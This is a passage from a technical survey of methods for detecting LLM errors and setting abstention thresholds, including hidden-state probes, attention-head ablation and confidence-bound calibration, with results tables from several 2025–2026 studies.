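A probe may also pick up something simpler than correctness, such as the length of the input. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for this on 444 programming tasks. A probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. A stricter control uses a linear fit on prompt length to predict each number in the hidden state, subtracts that prediction, and trains the probe on the remainder.

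Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, probed the hidden state at the first output token, so they could flag an error before the model had finished answering. For each of six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, they trained a probe on about 5,200 graded TriviaQA questions, asked without documents. The probes' accuracy averaged 74%, only 11 points above the 63% from always guessing the more common outcome, and their AUROC averaged 0.68.

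Classifiers did better with features from the logit lens, which computes token probabilities for each intermediate layer by multiplying its hidden states by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. Classifiers trained on the entropy and similar features of these probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.81. The most important features came from the last layer, where they simply measure output confidence. But classifiers that used only the other layers beat those that used only the last, so the earlier layers seem to contain some information that the last layer lacks.

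Liu and colleagues also gave four of the models true documents of up to about 500 tokens and versions with the answer falsified. A score based on attention and hidden states was higher with the true document in 79% of cases, while the models' stated confidence was higher in only about 20%. Ties counted as failures, which probably explains why stated confidence fell so far below 50%. The internal score seems to respond to false text, but a gate receives only one version of a document, so it can't make this comparison.

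### Detecting missing evidence

Some probes predict whether the text contains the answer at all. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026), the probe is a single direction in the space of hidden states. For each layer and token position, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

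$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answerable}}$$

They then added each candidate $v$ to the model's hidden states while it ran, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". To score a new question, they scaled this direction to length 1 and took its dot product with the question's hidden state.

Lavi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four sets of questions about passages and short documents, using 2,000 labeled questions from each set to find the direction and set its threshold. The direction detected far more unanswerable questions than the models declined to answer. On RepLiQA, whose documents are not on the web, Llama declined 42% of the unanswerable questions when told to abstain if necessary, while the direction identified 96%.

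The next table gives macro-F1, averaged over both models and all pairs of datasets. The classifier is a logistic regression on the hidden states.

| Method | Same dataset | New dataset | New dataset, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.871 | 0.673 | – |
| Direction | 0.831 | 0.708 | 0.805 |

Most of the direction's drop in performance on new data came from its threshold. With a direction and threshold from SQuAD, the method labeled 98% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions correctly for Llama, but it also rejected so many answerable ones that macro-F1 was 0.486. Resetting the threshold raised macro-F1 to 0.770. Only the direction got a new threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that it transfers better than a classifier when both get one.

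*Knowing When to Stop* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) probed attention heads on much longer inputs, ranging from about 500 to 40,000 tokens across six datasets. The model receives the text in steps of 10%, and after each step a small group of classifiers uses the outputs of five attention heads to predict whether the text so far is enough to answer the question. The training labels come from the position of the last piece of evidence in the text.

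| Model | Asking the model | Attention-head probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.526 | 0.883 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.697 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.783 | 0.872 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.831 | 0.911 |

These are F1 scores. If the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a rule that always stops after 40% of the text would score about 0.78, so the probes' advantage over a trivial rule is smaller than it appears from the table. Stopping early cut the token count by a factor of 1.27 on the long inputs and barely changed average accuracy, which was 30.8%, compared with 30.3% with the full text.

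Every input in this experiment contained its evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would continue to output "not enough" to the end of a text that never mentions the river. Stopping early is also risky when texts contradict themselves. If a note near the end replaces the river's code, a model that stops at the first code will never read the note.

### Feature gaps in questions about documents

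Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from a comparison between the model and an ideal version of it, the same model with the best possible prompt. If their last hidden states are $h$ and $h^*$, and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, the divergence between their output distributions has an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P) \leq 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^* - h\|$$

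The limit holds because a small change in the hidden state can change each token's score, and so its log-probability, only by a limited amount. Nobody can observe $h^*$, so the researchers approximate the gap with three features they expect to matter when a model answers from a document. To find each feature's direction, they run the model twice on the same labeled questions and take the main direction in which its hidden states differ between the runs.

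| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the text | "look at the context" | "use your own knowledge" |
| Comprehension | Original text | Text with the right answer added |
| Honesty | "be honest" | "be a liar" |

For a new answer, the method takes the dot product of the average hidden state with each direction and combines the three results using trained weights. The mathematical limit motivates this score but doesn't guarantee it works, since the three features are a guess and the weights come from graded answers. The choice of directions matters. On Qasper with Llama 3.1 8B, the method had a PRR of 0.65, compared with 0.35 when it used three random directions.

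The evaluation compared output probabilities, attention and hidden states on fairly long inputs, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The supervised methods used 256 graded answers, and semantic entropy used five samples. The table shows AUROC averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Lookback Lens | Hidden-state classifier | Feature gaps |
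|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia passages) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qasper (research papers) | 0.69 | 0.68 | – | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.69 | 0.72 | – | 0.69 | 0.70 |

On HotpotQA, all three internal methods clearly beat perplexity. On NarrativeQA, which has the longest texts, their lead almost disappeared, and semantic entropy did best. About 13% of these inputs exceeded Mistral's limit of 32,000 tokens, and Bakman and colleagues attribute Mistral's poor result with feature gaps (an AUROC of 0.65) to this. But with Llama, which has a longer limit, the hidden-state classifier also did worse than perplexity. The datasets differ in more than length, so these results don't establish that length caused the change, but they do show that a probe's lead on short passages may not carry over to long documents.

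Lookback Lens has no figures for the two longer datasets because collecting all the attention weights ran out of memory on eight 40 GB GPUs. Feature gaps lost accuracy on some models when trained with fewer labels. On Qasper, cutting the labels from 256 to 64 reduced PRR from 0.59 to 0.41 for Qwen but made no real difference for Llama. Feature gaps transferred better between datasets than the hidden-state classifier.

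Researchers can also use a labeled dataset to train a model that judges answers from their text. *SIRIN* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind had an AUROC 5.5 to 9.0 points higher than the best probe on the RAGTruth benchmark. The probes were at a disadvantage because they used hidden states from a different model than the one that wrote the answers.

### Testing what an internal signal adds

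A probe can outperform output confidence without providing any new information. In *Grad Detect* (2026), an activation probe beat every output-based method on TriviaQA by 2 to 6 points. If such a probe had only learned a cleaner version of the information in the output probabilities, a gate combining the two would do no better than the probe alone. A much weaker signal could help more if it detected errors that output confidence misses.

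The right test fits two predictors of correctness on the same questions. For long-context models, both should include the input length $n$:

$$P_{\text{base}} = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 \ln n), \qquad P_{\text{both}} = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 c + \gamma_2 \ln n + \gamma_3 z)$$

where $c$ is output confidence and $z$ is the internal signal. The value of $z$ is the improvement from the first predictor to the second on questions that neither has seen, measured by AUROC and by selective risk at the same coverage. If $z$ comes from a trained probe, the second predictor needs probe scores for questions outside the probe's own training data. A probe looks more accurate on questions it has already seen, so the predictor would otherwise give it too much weight.

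No published study appears to have measured token log-probabilities, attention statistics and cache measures together on the same long-context questions to test what internal signals add to output confidence. Bakman and colleagues come closest on long inputs, but they compared signals one at a time and included no cache measures. Qiu and colleagues combined attention and cache measures in their study of compression. All ten of their main measures beat chance, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87, but they tested how well the measures predicted which answers compression had spoiled, not which answers were wrong.

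The most careful version of the test on short inputs is by Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline combined the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and confidence signals including token scores, agreement between samples and stated confidence. They then added one score from a hidden-state probe. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks: recalling the catalog number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and answering multiple-choice questions.

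| Task | Gain in AUROC, Qwen | Gain in AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling catalog numbers | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically significant. They were smallest on the recall task, even though the probe alone did better there than on multiple choice. The models invented some catalog numbers repeatedly, and the number Qwen gave was enough on its own to reach an AUROC of 0.983, so the probe could add almost nothing. On multiple choice, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline used the full text of Llama's response as well as the chosen option.

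The choice of baseline mattered just as much in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studied a model that passes its hidden state through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to log-probabilities raised AUROC from 0.530 to 0.683. A baseline that also included features of the question reached 0.681 without hidden states, and adding them raised AUROC by only 0.053, with a margin of error that included zero. About two thirds of the apparent gain came from information about which questions were hard.

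### Confident errors

A probe can help most among confident answers, where output confidence has failed to flag the errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on two sets of financial questions with three model families. On TAT-QA, one of the two sets, a probe and a trained combination of four output signals were statistically indistinguishable over all answers. Among confident answers, the output signals fell toward chance, and the probe led the combination by 0.06 to 0.12 in AUROC on TAT-QA and by 0.11 to 0.16 on the other set. Combining the probe with the output signals beat the probe alone in five of six cases, so the output signals still added some information.

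In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) looked at what this means for selective answering. They trained a logistic-regression probe on hidden states from the prompt, and a second logistic regression that combined the probe's score with one entropy-based score. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short trivia and medical questions. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA for each signal alone, and the rank correlation between them.

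| Measure | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.888 | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| Correlation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero because all the samples agreed, but some of those answers were wrong. The probe gave these tied answers different scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

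Averaged over the four models, the combined score improved AUROC and excess AURC in most comparisons with entropy alone. The difference was clearest for Ministral on biomedical questions, where the combined scores could bring selective risk down to 15% without the system declining nearly everything, as it had to with the entropy-based scores. Results were weakest on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet a target error rate.

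Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that training the combining step on the same questions as the probe slightly biases the results in favor of the combination. They also added the probe to one entropy score at a time, so the gains might shrink against a stronger baseline, as they did for Li and colleagues.

### Switching off attention heads

Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information (ASMI) is a method for finding confident errors without graded answers. It randomly switches off some of the model's attention heads and checks whether the answer changes. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) reason in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* that several heads usually support a sound answer, so losing a few should change little. An answer that depends on one or two heads is fragile, even if the model gives it a high probability.

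1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The software picks a layer about 60% of the way through the model and switches off each of its heads with a probability of 15%.
3. It runs the remaining layers again on the same answer, and records the token probabilities $p_t^{(s)}$ at each position $t$.
4. It repeats this with $S = 40$ random selections of heads and measures how much the results disagree.

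The measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the selection of heads and the predicted token:

$$\mathrm{MI}_t = H(\bar{p}_t) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p_t^{(s)}\big), \qquad \bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_t^{(s)}$$

where $H$ is entropy. Suppose the model confidently gives the river's code as 7350, the rival. In 30 of the 40 runs the first token, "73", has a probability of 0.98, but in the other ten "48" has 0.98, and each time the other token gets the rest. The averaged probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26, with an entropy of 0.57. Each single run has an entropy of only 0.10, so the mutual information is about 0.48. If all 40 runs had given 0.74 and 0.26, the averaged entropy would be the same but the mutual information would be zero. The measure therefore ignores uncertainty that stays the same whichever heads are missing.

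The main version, Sem-ASMI, multiplies $\mathrm{MI}_t$ by $1 - A_t$, where $A_t$ measures how similar in meaning the competing tokens are, so that a switch from "sleep" to "sleeping" doesn't count as disagreement. An answer's score is the average over its tokens.

Kim and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks that supply a text (CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA, which uses simple artificial stories) and on TriviaQA without documents. The median inputs were 175 to 490 tokens long. On the tasks with a text, the best version of ASMI matched or beat the strongest of 17 other methods in eight of twelve model-task combinations. On TriviaQA, it did no better than the summed log-probability, which requires no extra computation. The researchers had predicted this, since attention heads matter most when the model has to retrieve the answer from the input.

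They also ran the added-value test by adding Sem-ASMI to the summed log-probability and entropy. With Qwen3 4B, this raised AUROC by 0.020 on BabiQA and 0.018 on CoQA. The gain on SQuAD was 0.007 with one set of random selections and 0.001 with another. With Qwen3 8B, the gains were 0.019 on BabiQA, 0.007 on CoQA and 0.004 on SQuAD, and only the BabiQA gain was statistically significant. AUROC did not rise on TriviaQA for either model.

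The extra information was mostly about confident answers. Among BabiQA answers with above-median confidence, 31% of the fragile ones were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. In the next table, the system takes the more confident half of its answers and withholds half of those, chosen by either Sem-ASMI or entropy, so it answers 25% of all questions.

| Task | Error rate at 50% coverage | 25% coverage, Sem-ASMI | 25% coverage, entropy |
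|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

At 25% coverage, Sem-ASMI is better than entropy by 3.6 percentage points on both tasks with a supplied text.

At higher coverage the benefit disappeared. The researchers trained one selector on the summed log-probability and entropy, and another on those two plus Sem-ASMI. At 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, the difference between their risk-coverage curves was within noise on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to fitting a single selector to all the answers, which averages the confident ones, where the signal helps, with the rest. A selector that gave Sem-ASMI more weight when confidence is high might do better, but they tested only the simple form. The method could help a cautious operator who answers only a small share of questions, but there is no evidence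 so far that it helps one who wants to answer most of them.

ASMI may also need a lot of computation on long inputs. Its 40 partial runs take about 16 times as much computation as scoring the answer once, and each run covers the input as well as the answer. On CoQA, Sem-ASMI took 6.4 seconds per question, while semantic entropy with ten samples took 8.7 seconds. With 100,000 tokens of input, Sem-ASMI could become the slower method, because sampling can reuse the key-value cache.

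### A comparison from models that read images

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of attention, output confidence and hidden states. It tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The table shows AUROC on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

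| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of attention over the image | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The attention signals measured how concentrated a model's attention was and how many separate regions it covered. Neither was related to correctness. Yet the models did need the regions they attended to, because hiding the 30% of the image that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 points for LLaVA and 11 for PaliGemma. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 of LLaVA's layers predicted correctness better than the two signals, with an AUROC of 0.725, but still did much worse than the probe.

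Across four benchmarks, the probe beat output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma, it lost on general questions about images (0.795 against 0.892) and on questions about text in images (0.806 against 0.859), so output confidence was not always as weak as it looked on the yes-or-no test. Mann and colleagues did not combine the signals or include the answer itself in their baselines. If most errors were a wrong "yes", a predictor based only on the model's answer would beat chance, and part of the probe's success could come from detecting that answer.

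### Signals side by side

The best results below come from different models and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. When a signal has results at several lengths, the table usually shows the result for the longest.

| Signal | Source | Best result | Inputs tested | Access | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Bakman and colleagues | AUROC 0.73 | Stories, 13% over 32,000 tokens | Token log-probabilities | None | Almost none |
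| Semantic entropy | Bakman and colleagues | AUROC 0.75 | Same stories | Sampled answers | None | Five extra answers, plus grouping |
| Lookback Lens | Bakman and colleagues | AUROC 0.75 | Wikipedia passages | All attention weights | 256 graded answers | Ran out of memory on longer texts |
| Evidence attention mass | Liu | Explained 33% of the variance in loss | 8,000–32,000 tokens | Attention weights of one token | Marked evidence in every input | Low |
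| Bound on compression error | Xie and Alanwar | AUROC 0.57 on real documents | 6,000–16,000 tokens | Key-value cache | None | Needs random dropping of entries |
| Hidden-state classifier | Bakman and colleagues | AUROC 0.71 | Same stories | Hidden states | 256 graded answers | Almost none after training |
| Feature gaps | Bakman and colleagues | AUROC 0.74 | Same stories | Hidden states | 256 graded answers | Three dot products |
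| Direction for unanswerable questions | Lavi and colleagues | Macro-F1 0.96 | Passages and short documents | Hidden states | 2,000 labeled questions | One dot product |
| Attention-head probes for sufficient text | Xie and colleagues | F1 0.91 | 500–40,000 tokens | Outputs of five heads | Position of the evidence | Reading the text in ten steps |
| Entropy with a probe | Phillips and colleagues | Lower excess AURC in most comparisons | Short questions | Output probabilities and hidden states | Graded answers | Low, unless the entropy needs samples |
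| Sem-ASMI | Kim and colleagues | 5.6% errors at 25% coverage, against 9.2% with entropy | Medians of 175–490 tokens | Ability to switch heads off | None | 40 partial runs |

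## Setting the threshold for answering

A gate needs a threshold as well as a signal. An operator can derive the threshold from how much harm a wrong answer would do, or set a limit on selective risk and find the thresholds that keep the risk within it.

### Weighing errors against abstentions

Suppose a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, giving it has an expected reward of

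$$p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t = p - t$$

so answering pays exactly when $p > t$. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, then $t/(1-t) = 9$ and $t = 0.9$. This is Chow's rule with $t = 1-d$.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a rule in benchmark prompts. It divides the rewards by $1-t$, so a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 0.9.

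The rule compares $p$ with a fixed number, so it works only if $p$ is close to the true probability of being correct. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions without documents and then judge its answers by self-verification. They applied the rule to the raw probability of "True" and to a version calibrated by logistic regression on 500 other graded questions. The table averages the results for $t = 0.65$ and $t = 0.85$, except for selective risk, which is computed on the pooled answers returned at both thresholds.

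| Score | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk | Reward per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Calibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |

The two scores rank the answers identically, but a system using the raw score would have done better never to answer. If the operator had decided to answer only the 20% of questions with the highest scores, both scores would have selected the same answers. Fixing the coverage this way requires only a ranking, and the operator can do it without graded answers by setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores on a sample of typical questions. However, a fixed coverage doesn't control how many of the returned answers are wrong.

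Stating $t$ in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer does not reliably make it follow the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions without documents. At $t = 0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The threshold still had little effect when the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct. The paper also cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as $t$ rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than a model that always abstains. Comparing a score with $t$ in ordinary software at least ensures that raising $t$ never increases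 coverage.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator who can't quantify the harm of errors may still be able to set a limit, such as at most 5% of returned answers wrong. The obvious method is to grade a sample of answers and choose the lowest threshold at which the observed risk is within the limit. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested this with a limit of 15% on CoQA and on a set of medical multiple-choice questions. They used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 100 random splits of the data. On new questions, risk exceeded the limit in 61 to 72% of the splits. This happens because the method picks the lowest threshold that passes, which is often one where the graded sample happened to contain few errors.

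CIC, a method based on confidence intervals, allows for this luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe it in terms of uncertainty, so they look for the largest threshold that passes. With a confidence score, it is the lowest:

1. Run the finished system on a set of questions with known answers, the calibration set, and record each answer's score and whether it is wrong.
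2. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true selective risk from $n$ and $k$.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than the limit, $\alpha$.
5. If no threshold passes, report that the system can't meet the limit.

The true selective risk at the chosen threshold is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one calibration set in 20 may yield a threshold that is too lenient, and this would not be visible in the system's output.

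*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, works the same way. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with Qwen2.5 14B and a limit of 15%, it kept 85% of the correct answers. Conformal alignment, an earlier method with a guarantee, kept 49%.

### Two confidence bounds

The Hoeffding bound adds a margin to the observed risk that depends only on the number of accepted answers:

$$B_{\mathrm{H}} = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

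The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution. It is the highest risk $r$ at which a sample of $n$ answers has at least a $\delta$ probability of containing $k$ or fewer errors.

The case without errors is easy to work out. If the true risk is $r$, the chance that $n$ accepted answers are all correct is $(1-r)^n$. To certify a risk of 5% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $r = 0.05$:

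$$0.95^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

So the calibration set must contain at least 59 accepted answers, all correct. The Hoeffding bound requires 600, because its margin does not shrink when errors are rare, even though the error count then varies less. The next table extends this to samples with errors.

| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed, Clopper-Pearson | Accepted answers needed, Hoeffding |
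|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 600 |
| 1 | 93 | 639 |
| 2 | 124 | 677 |
| 4 | 181 | 751 |
| 8 | 286 | 891 |

These are accepted answers, so a system that answers 30% of questions needs about 200 graded questions to get 59 of them.

Dong and Shinnou's results show the same gap. They tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA without documents, using semantic entropy as the signal. With a limit of 5%, the Hoeffding bound gave no threshold in any of 100 splits for six of the models. The Clopper-Pearson bound gave one in every split for four models and in 96 splits for a fifth. Lin and Dong compared both bounds with the observed risk for Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA's short passages, using a limit of 15%.

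| Threshold chosen by | Coverage | Selective risk | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk | 55.8% | 16.6% | 67% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound | 35.4% | 12.6% | 3% |
| Hoeffding bound | 30.1% | 11.1% | 1% |

The guarantee therefore lowered coverage by about 20 percentage points. Lin and Dong's own method recovered some of this loss, reaching 42.6% coverage, but it exceeded the limit in 14% of the splits because its guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large.

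For the same data and $\delta$, the Clopper-Pearson bound is never higher than the Hoeffding bound, so it never accepts fewer answers. But Wang and colleagues report that the Hoeffding version of COIN generally kept more correct answers on CommonsenseQA. This is because they count a split as zero if the risk on the test questions exceeds the limit. The Clopper-Pearson version's risk is closer to the limit, so more of its splits count as zero.

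### Trying many thresholds

Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one bound is too low would be 64%. Tests at neighboring thresholds share most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of $K$ thresholds at $\delta/K$. Testing 100 thresholds instead of one raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% error limit only from 59 to 149. The operator must fix the list of thresholds before looking at which answers are wrong.

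Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. It starts with the strictest threshold, moves to more lenient ones in a set order and stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold whose true risk is over the limit only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* that this argument holds even if risk does not rise steadily along the sequence.

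A threshold that accepts only ten answers can't pass a 5% test even if all ten are correct, so the choice of starting threshold matters. COIN's formula requires every stricter threshold to pass, so applied literally, it would fail at the first step. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) started with thresholds that accepted at least 20 answers. With 20 answers, all correct, the Hoeffding bound is still 27% under Kotte's settings. This may be one reason Kotte could certify only 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit with that bound, although high error rates explain many of the failures.

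CIC's proof uses the Bonferroni correction, but its published algorithm does not. The algorithm tests every observed score at the full $\delta$ and continues after a failure, so neither argument applies to it. For Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, the algorithm found a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average risk in those 14 was 5.5%, which is consistent with thresholds passing the test by chance. This estimate is rough because the system answered about 4% of the questions in these splits.

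An operator with enough data can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one graded set and computing a single bound on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives proofs for both this approach and the Bonferroni correction.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It also applies only to the system as tested. An operator who changes the model, the prompt or the degree of cache compression needs to recalibrate the threshold, because the scores and errors may change too. "Wrong" means whatever the grader marked as wrong, so if the grader accepts answers copied from a rival statement, the certified risk will be too low.

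The limit also applies to the average over all accepted answers, so some kinds of question can have a much higher risk. Kang and colleagues used the same kind of test to certify cache compression instead of answers. Their limit allowed compression to lower the score by more than 0.10 on at most 5% of requests. Three compression methods met this limit with Llama 3.1 8B on RULER with 32,000 tokens. On new requests, such drops occurred in 2.8 to 3.5% of cases overall, but in 9, 15 and 29% of cases on the task of finding the most common words.

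Some methods give a weaker guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In its example, calibrating on 300 problems keeps the expected share below 6.4%. If the system answered only a fifth of the problems, almost a third of its answers could still be wrong.

### When the inputs get longer

A threshold certified on short inputs can exceed its risk limit on long ones, even if the signal works equally well on both. Suppose 65% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones clear the threshold, whatever the input length. The operator calibrates on 1,000 short inputs, and the model answers 90% of them correctly. The system accepts 600 answers, 15 of them wrong. The observed risk is 2.5% and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is just under 4%, so the threshold meets a 5% risk limit.

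| 1,000 inputs | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 90% accuracy | 585 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Long, 80% accuracy | 520 | 30 | 5.5% |
| Long, 50% accuracy | 325 | 75 | 18.8% |
| Long, 50% accuracy, 30% of wrong answers clear the threshold | 325 | 150 | 31.6% |

A ten-point fall in accuracy, about the median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens in the earlier comparison of 26 models, is enough to exceed the limit. AUROC can be identical in the first three rows, so a signal that ranks answers equally well at every length doesn't ensure that the guarantee holds. The last row shows what could happen if the long inputs also contained rival statements that the model confidently copied.

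Recalibrating may reveal that the limit is out of reach for most questions. Kotte gives the minimum share of questions that any system must decline if its error rate without abstention, $\mu$, is above the limit:

$$\text{abstention} \geq \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

With 50% accuracy and a 5% limit, even a perfect signal would have to withhold 47% of the answers.

No published study appears to have set a threshold on short inputs and then measured its risk on long ones. The closest evidence comes from studies that calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. Terven and colleagues calibrated their score on TriviaQA and applied it to NQ-Open, which also has short questions. At $t = 0.65$, a calibrated score should keep selective risk below 35%. The measured risk was 23% on TriviaQA and 63% on NQ-Open, although strict exact-match grading inflated both figures. Kotte moved thresholds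 between datasets 16 times, and risk exceeded the 10% limit in 14 cases. These were hard cases, since the models got 40 to 84% of the new questions wrong without abstention. By contrast, Goren and colleagues set thresholds on one test of factual writing and found that risk on another stayed broadly near the target.

Kang and colleagues' results show that a setting may not carry over even between long-context benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, they certified SnapKV with 75% of the cache kept on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. On RULER at 32,000 tokens, it failed even with 80% kept, because 10.4% of requests lost more than the tolerated amount.

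### Separate thresholds for each length

An operator can set a separate threshold for each range of input lengths, but each range needs its own calibration set. Suppose the true risk at a suitable threshold is 2% and the limit is 5%. With 300 accepted answers, the Clopper-Pearson bound allows up to eight errors, and the threshold has about an 85% chance of passing. At 40% coverage, this takes 750 graded questions per range, or 3,000 for four ranges. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once, each test must use $\delta/4$, which raises the minimum number of accepted answers needed to pass with no errors from 59 to 86.

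Labeling long inputs also takes more work, because someone may have to search 100,000 tokens to find the right answer or confirm that there isn't one. Planting known facts in long documents takes less work, but a calibration set built this way may not resemble users' questions.

In Liu's retrieval task, rival statements did far more harm than length, so length may not be the best way to group questions for separate thresholds. For a collection of contracts with many near-identical clauses, it could be better to group questions by how many passages resemble each one. The operator can check this on a small graded sample before paying for a full calibration set.

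An option that needs fewer labels is to fit a predictor of correctness from both the signal and the input length, and set one threshold on its output. If long inputs are riskier, they then need a higher signal to be answered. Kotte proves that the guarantee still holds as long as the predictor is fitted on data outside the calibration set. However, the guarantee would cover only the overall mix of lengths, and would no longer hold if users began to send more long documents. Separate thresholds are therefore worth the extra labels when the mix is likely to change or when the limit has to hold for long documents in particular. If there are too few labels to certify a threshold for the longest inputs, the system can decline those questions or pass them to a person.

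Checking answers after deployment can reveal a shift, but Kotte proves that if only returned answers are graded, no method can guarantee staying within the limit at all times under arbitrary shifts, unless it never answers. A method that adjusted the threshold using only these grades exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 dataset changes. A monitor that also received grades for withheld answers never exceeded it.

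## Whether output confidence should decide when to abstain

The simplest method sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and withholds answers whose total falls below a threshold. It doesn't need a trained classifier or a second run of the model. On trivia questions, output scores that take this little computation did about as well as sampling ten answers or repeatedly switching off attention heads.

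The four main objections to using output confidence to decide when to abstain are that the model may be confident and wrong, the text may not contain the answer, someone may have planted a false answer in the text, and the provider may not return log-probabilities.

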